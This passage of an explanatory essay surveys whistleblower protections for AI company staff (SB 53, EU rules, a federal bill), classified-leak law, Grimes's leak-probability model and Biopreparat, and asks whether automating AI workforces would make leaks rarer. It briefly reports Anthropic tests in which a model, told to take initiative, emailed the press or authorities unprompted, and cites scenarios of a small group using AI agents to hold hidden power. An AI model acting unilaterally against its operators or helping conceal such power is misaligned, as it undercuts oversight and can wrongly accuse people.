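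Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. These rules address part of what happened at OpenAI, because a company would have to tell its board about a warning sent through the channel, although the rules do not require anyone to act on it.

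LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that the law also helps other employees. California already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so that protection now covers any of its employees who report such violations. An engineer who knows that the company monitors less than it promised could tell the attorney general, even if nobody has been hurt.

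SB 53 has large gaps, however. Before reporting a danger, an employee would have to judge whether it reached the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths, and LawAI expects this to deter people. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and can cover significant harm to one person. SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing, or outside evaluators, such as those who examined OpenAI after the July attack.

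LawAI also criticises the definition for leaving out cyberattacks and other crimes that a person directs a model to commit. An employee who found executives secretly using a model to hack their opponents, much as in Apollo's second scenario, might therefore have no catastrophic risk to report under SB 53. But hacking is a crime, so California's older law would protect the employee. The omission matters more for a plan that is dangerous but lawful, or one that the employee cannot show to be illegal.

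The maximum state fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly 200 times the fine. An employee can also sue for damages, which may deter a company more than the fine. SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. From January 2027, the attorney general will report annually on what employees have disclosed, but only in anonymised totals.

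The two OpenAI employees complained to people with authority over them, which is one of the routes SB 53 protects. To rely on its rules for catastrophic risk, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that weak monitoring posed a danger on that scale, and OpenAI could have disputed that they had it. Their case would have been much stronger if the monitoring fell short of OpenAI's published framework. The law does not expressly protect them for showing the emails to the *New York Times*.

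The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many areas of law and protects a wider group than SB 53, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's actions. LawAI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. To be protected, a whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. Unlike SB 53, the directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or when there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

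The EU's AI Office opened its own channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and remain anonymous while exchanging further messages with the office. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but the EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably not help her much if an American employer dismissed her.

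The directive protects reports about breaches, so gaps in the AI Act also limit which reports it protects. The Act excludes military systems, and it is unclear how it treats models that never leave the company. An employee who reports either kind of system could find that there was no breach to report. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, would depend less on finding a breach. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect an employee who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that federal employees have had for decades. The bill sets no threshold of 50 deaths. Companies could not use arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep a dispute out of court. A whistleblower would have six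 years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no financial rewards, unlike the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme.

Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. At the end of November, lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in that bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

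These protections do little for employees of a private operator that quietly runs an open-weight model in California. SB 53's special rights apply only at frontier developers, so these employees would have to rely on general law and show that they reasonably believed somebody had broken a rule.

### Staff with security clearances

People who work on classified systems have separate routes for reporting misconduct. An employee or contractor of a US intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Members of the armed forces can complain to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and federal law protects them from retaliation.

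A serious problem in an intelligence activity can count as an urgent concern, but a difference of opinion about policy cannot. If an analyst discovered that information fabricated by a chatbot had nearly caused an armed boarding, a complaint about it would probably qualify. A complaint that the agency relied too heavily on chatbots might not, although raising it early enough could prevent such an incident.

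A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors, including AI companies that supply the Pentagon, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it has an exception for work with intelligence agencies. A bill to extend the protections for federal contractors was on the House of Representatives' calendar for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

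Anyone who takes classified information to a journalist risks prison. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each offence, and US courts have not accepted a defence that the public needed to know. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents on drone strikes, which The Intercept published in 2015. They indicated that in one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets. A judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison in 2021. Outsiders could have counted some of the dead but had no list of targets to compare them with.

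The sources who told CNN about the Chinese ship may have run a similar risk, depending on what they revealed and whether they had permission. Such leaks may become rarer if federal employees have to sign more secrecy agreements. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) reported in September that the Trump administration was considering a drastic expansion of these agreements. The bill, from Democrats in Virginia, would let whistleblowers sue if their agency punished them for breaking such an agreement.

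One argument for treating classified leaks harshly is that a leaker may not know what else a document reveals, such as the name of a source, and cannot take the disclosure back. Secret channels to inspectors and Congress are supposed to resolve this by letting people report misconduct without publishing it. These channels protect secrets well, but even a successful complaint may leave the public knowing nothing.

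### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a secret can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He was interested in whether thousands of scientists could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, but the same sum applies to any secret that a group of people keeps. Let p be the chance that one insider gives the secret away in a year, N the number of insiders and t the number of years. The chance L that the secret has come out by then is:

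L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak in a year. Grimes treats that chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts the rate into the probability of exposure within t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the Tuskegee study, a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and PRISM, a US National Security Agency programme for collecting internet communications, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. PRISM had about 30,000 insiders and stayed secret for six years, so p comes to about 4 in a million if the secret had an even chance of surviving that long. Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

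With p at 4 in a million, 30,000 people have about an 11 per cent chance of a leak each year. Over ten years, the chance is L = 1 − exp(−1.13), or about 68 per cent, compared with about 1.2 per cent for 300 people. The FBI case gives a much higher p of about 245 in a million, for which Grimes assumed about 500 insiders and six years.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in ten years, p = 4 in a million | Chance of a leak in ten years, p = 245 in a million |
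|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 7% |

For a secret that 300 people know, the model gives 1 per cent or 51 per cent, depending on which of Grimes's cases provides the rate. Both columns show small groups keeping secrets better than large ones, but the formula produces that result for any value of p.

Three cases are too few to settle the leak rate, and because all three secrets came out, they make p, the chance that an insider leaks, look too high. Overcounting insiders makes p look too low. The figure used for PRISM is roughly the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 3,000 people knew, each of them was about ten times as likely to leak as Grimes calculated.

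The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk. Suppose instead that one person in 1,000 has a 0.4 per cent chance of leaking each year and nobody else would leak. The average annual chance is still 4 in a million, but a group of 300 has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no potential leaker (0.999^300). A very large project might stay secret for decades if its operator could recognise such people and keep them out, but it might be exposed within a year if the operator offended its most principled employees.

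The formula has a smaller mathematical problem. Its bracket can never exceed 1, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have only a 63 per cent chance of coming out in the first year. A simpler version, 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), avoids this. It gives 70 per cent for 30,000 people over ten years and the same 1.2 per cent as the original for 300, so the flaw matters little here.

People at AI companies seem to leak far more often than either rate implies. If 10,000 people at OpenAI and Anthropic had known about the debates that Mills described in November, the lower rate would predict 0.04 leakers a year, but she had more than two dozen sources. The figure of 10,000 is a guess. Telling a reporter about an argument at work is also much less dangerous than exposing a surveillance programme. The value of p depends on the secret, the penalty and how wrong insiders think the conduct is, so a rate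 from one setting is a poor guide to another.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From about 1974, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people.

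Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Outsiders knew that people had died, but for years they could not agree on the cause. Satellites could photograph the Soviet institutes, but a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines.

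In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He explained that the civilian network was part of a weapons programme and described its work on plague. Officials who had argued over scattered evidence now had an account from someone who had run part of the programme. Alibek added much more after he defected in 1992.

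Biopreparat had kept its purpose hidden for about 15 years. With 30,000 insiders and the lower rate, Grimes's formula gives an 82 per cent chance of exposure in that time. The case fits the model but cannot confirm it, and the match may be a coincidence. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, which should have made the secret safer. The Soviet Union also punished disclosure severely and controlled foreign travel. Pasechnik was unusual in how much he knew and in having a chance to leave.

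He also told a government rather than the public. Britain and the United States first used his information to press the Soviet leadership in private, and the public learned of the programme only some years later. If an engineer defected from a secret AI project, the receiving government might also keep the information from the public, particularly if it wanted to learn from the project or had a similar one of its own.

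### Would automation make leaks rarer?

Nobody has measured whether automation is reducing leaks from AI companies, though Apollo's scenario of a small group gaining hidden power through an AI workforce assumes that it would. What follows is inference from Grimes's model and from how whistleblowing works.

If a company replaced most of the people who knew about a project with AI agents, so that 30 people knew about it instead of 3,000, the chance of a leak in ten years would fall from 11 to 0.12 per cent at the lower rate, and from 99.5 to 7 per cent at the higher one. People in a smaller group may also be less willing to talk. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who made an anonymous report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. That may take some effort with 3,000 suspects, but with only five, management might guess correctly within a day. The remaining people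 would probably also be the most senior and have the most to lose, and the leadership could pick them for loyalty.

Fewer employees would also notice problems. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives knew enough about testing to see that the monitoring was poor. If agents ran the tests and other agents reviewed the results, there might be nobody who knew enough to send such an email.

Several things could instead make exposure more likely. If a company dismisses thousands of people, some will be angry and no longer depend on it for a salary, though what they know will slowly go out of date. Each remaining person would understand more of the project than a junior employee does now, so a single defector could reveal more, as Pasechnik did. The systems themselves might also report wrongdoing. In 2025, Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4, when given evidence of serious wrongdoing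 and told to take initiative, sometimes emailed the press or the authorities. But an operator can train a model not to do this or cut off its email, and a model that misread the evidence could accuse innocent people.

Automation is also unlikely to remove everyone outside the core group. A large project still needs people to supply its chips, repair its hardware and pay its bills. These people might reveal that a data centre exists, which would give a journalist or inspector a place to start, but they would know much less about what its models had done.

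In the near future, companies may therefore leak often but still keep a few secrets well. Thousands of employees can know that their company has a powerful unreleased model and argue about it with reporters, while only a handful know what the model has done recently.
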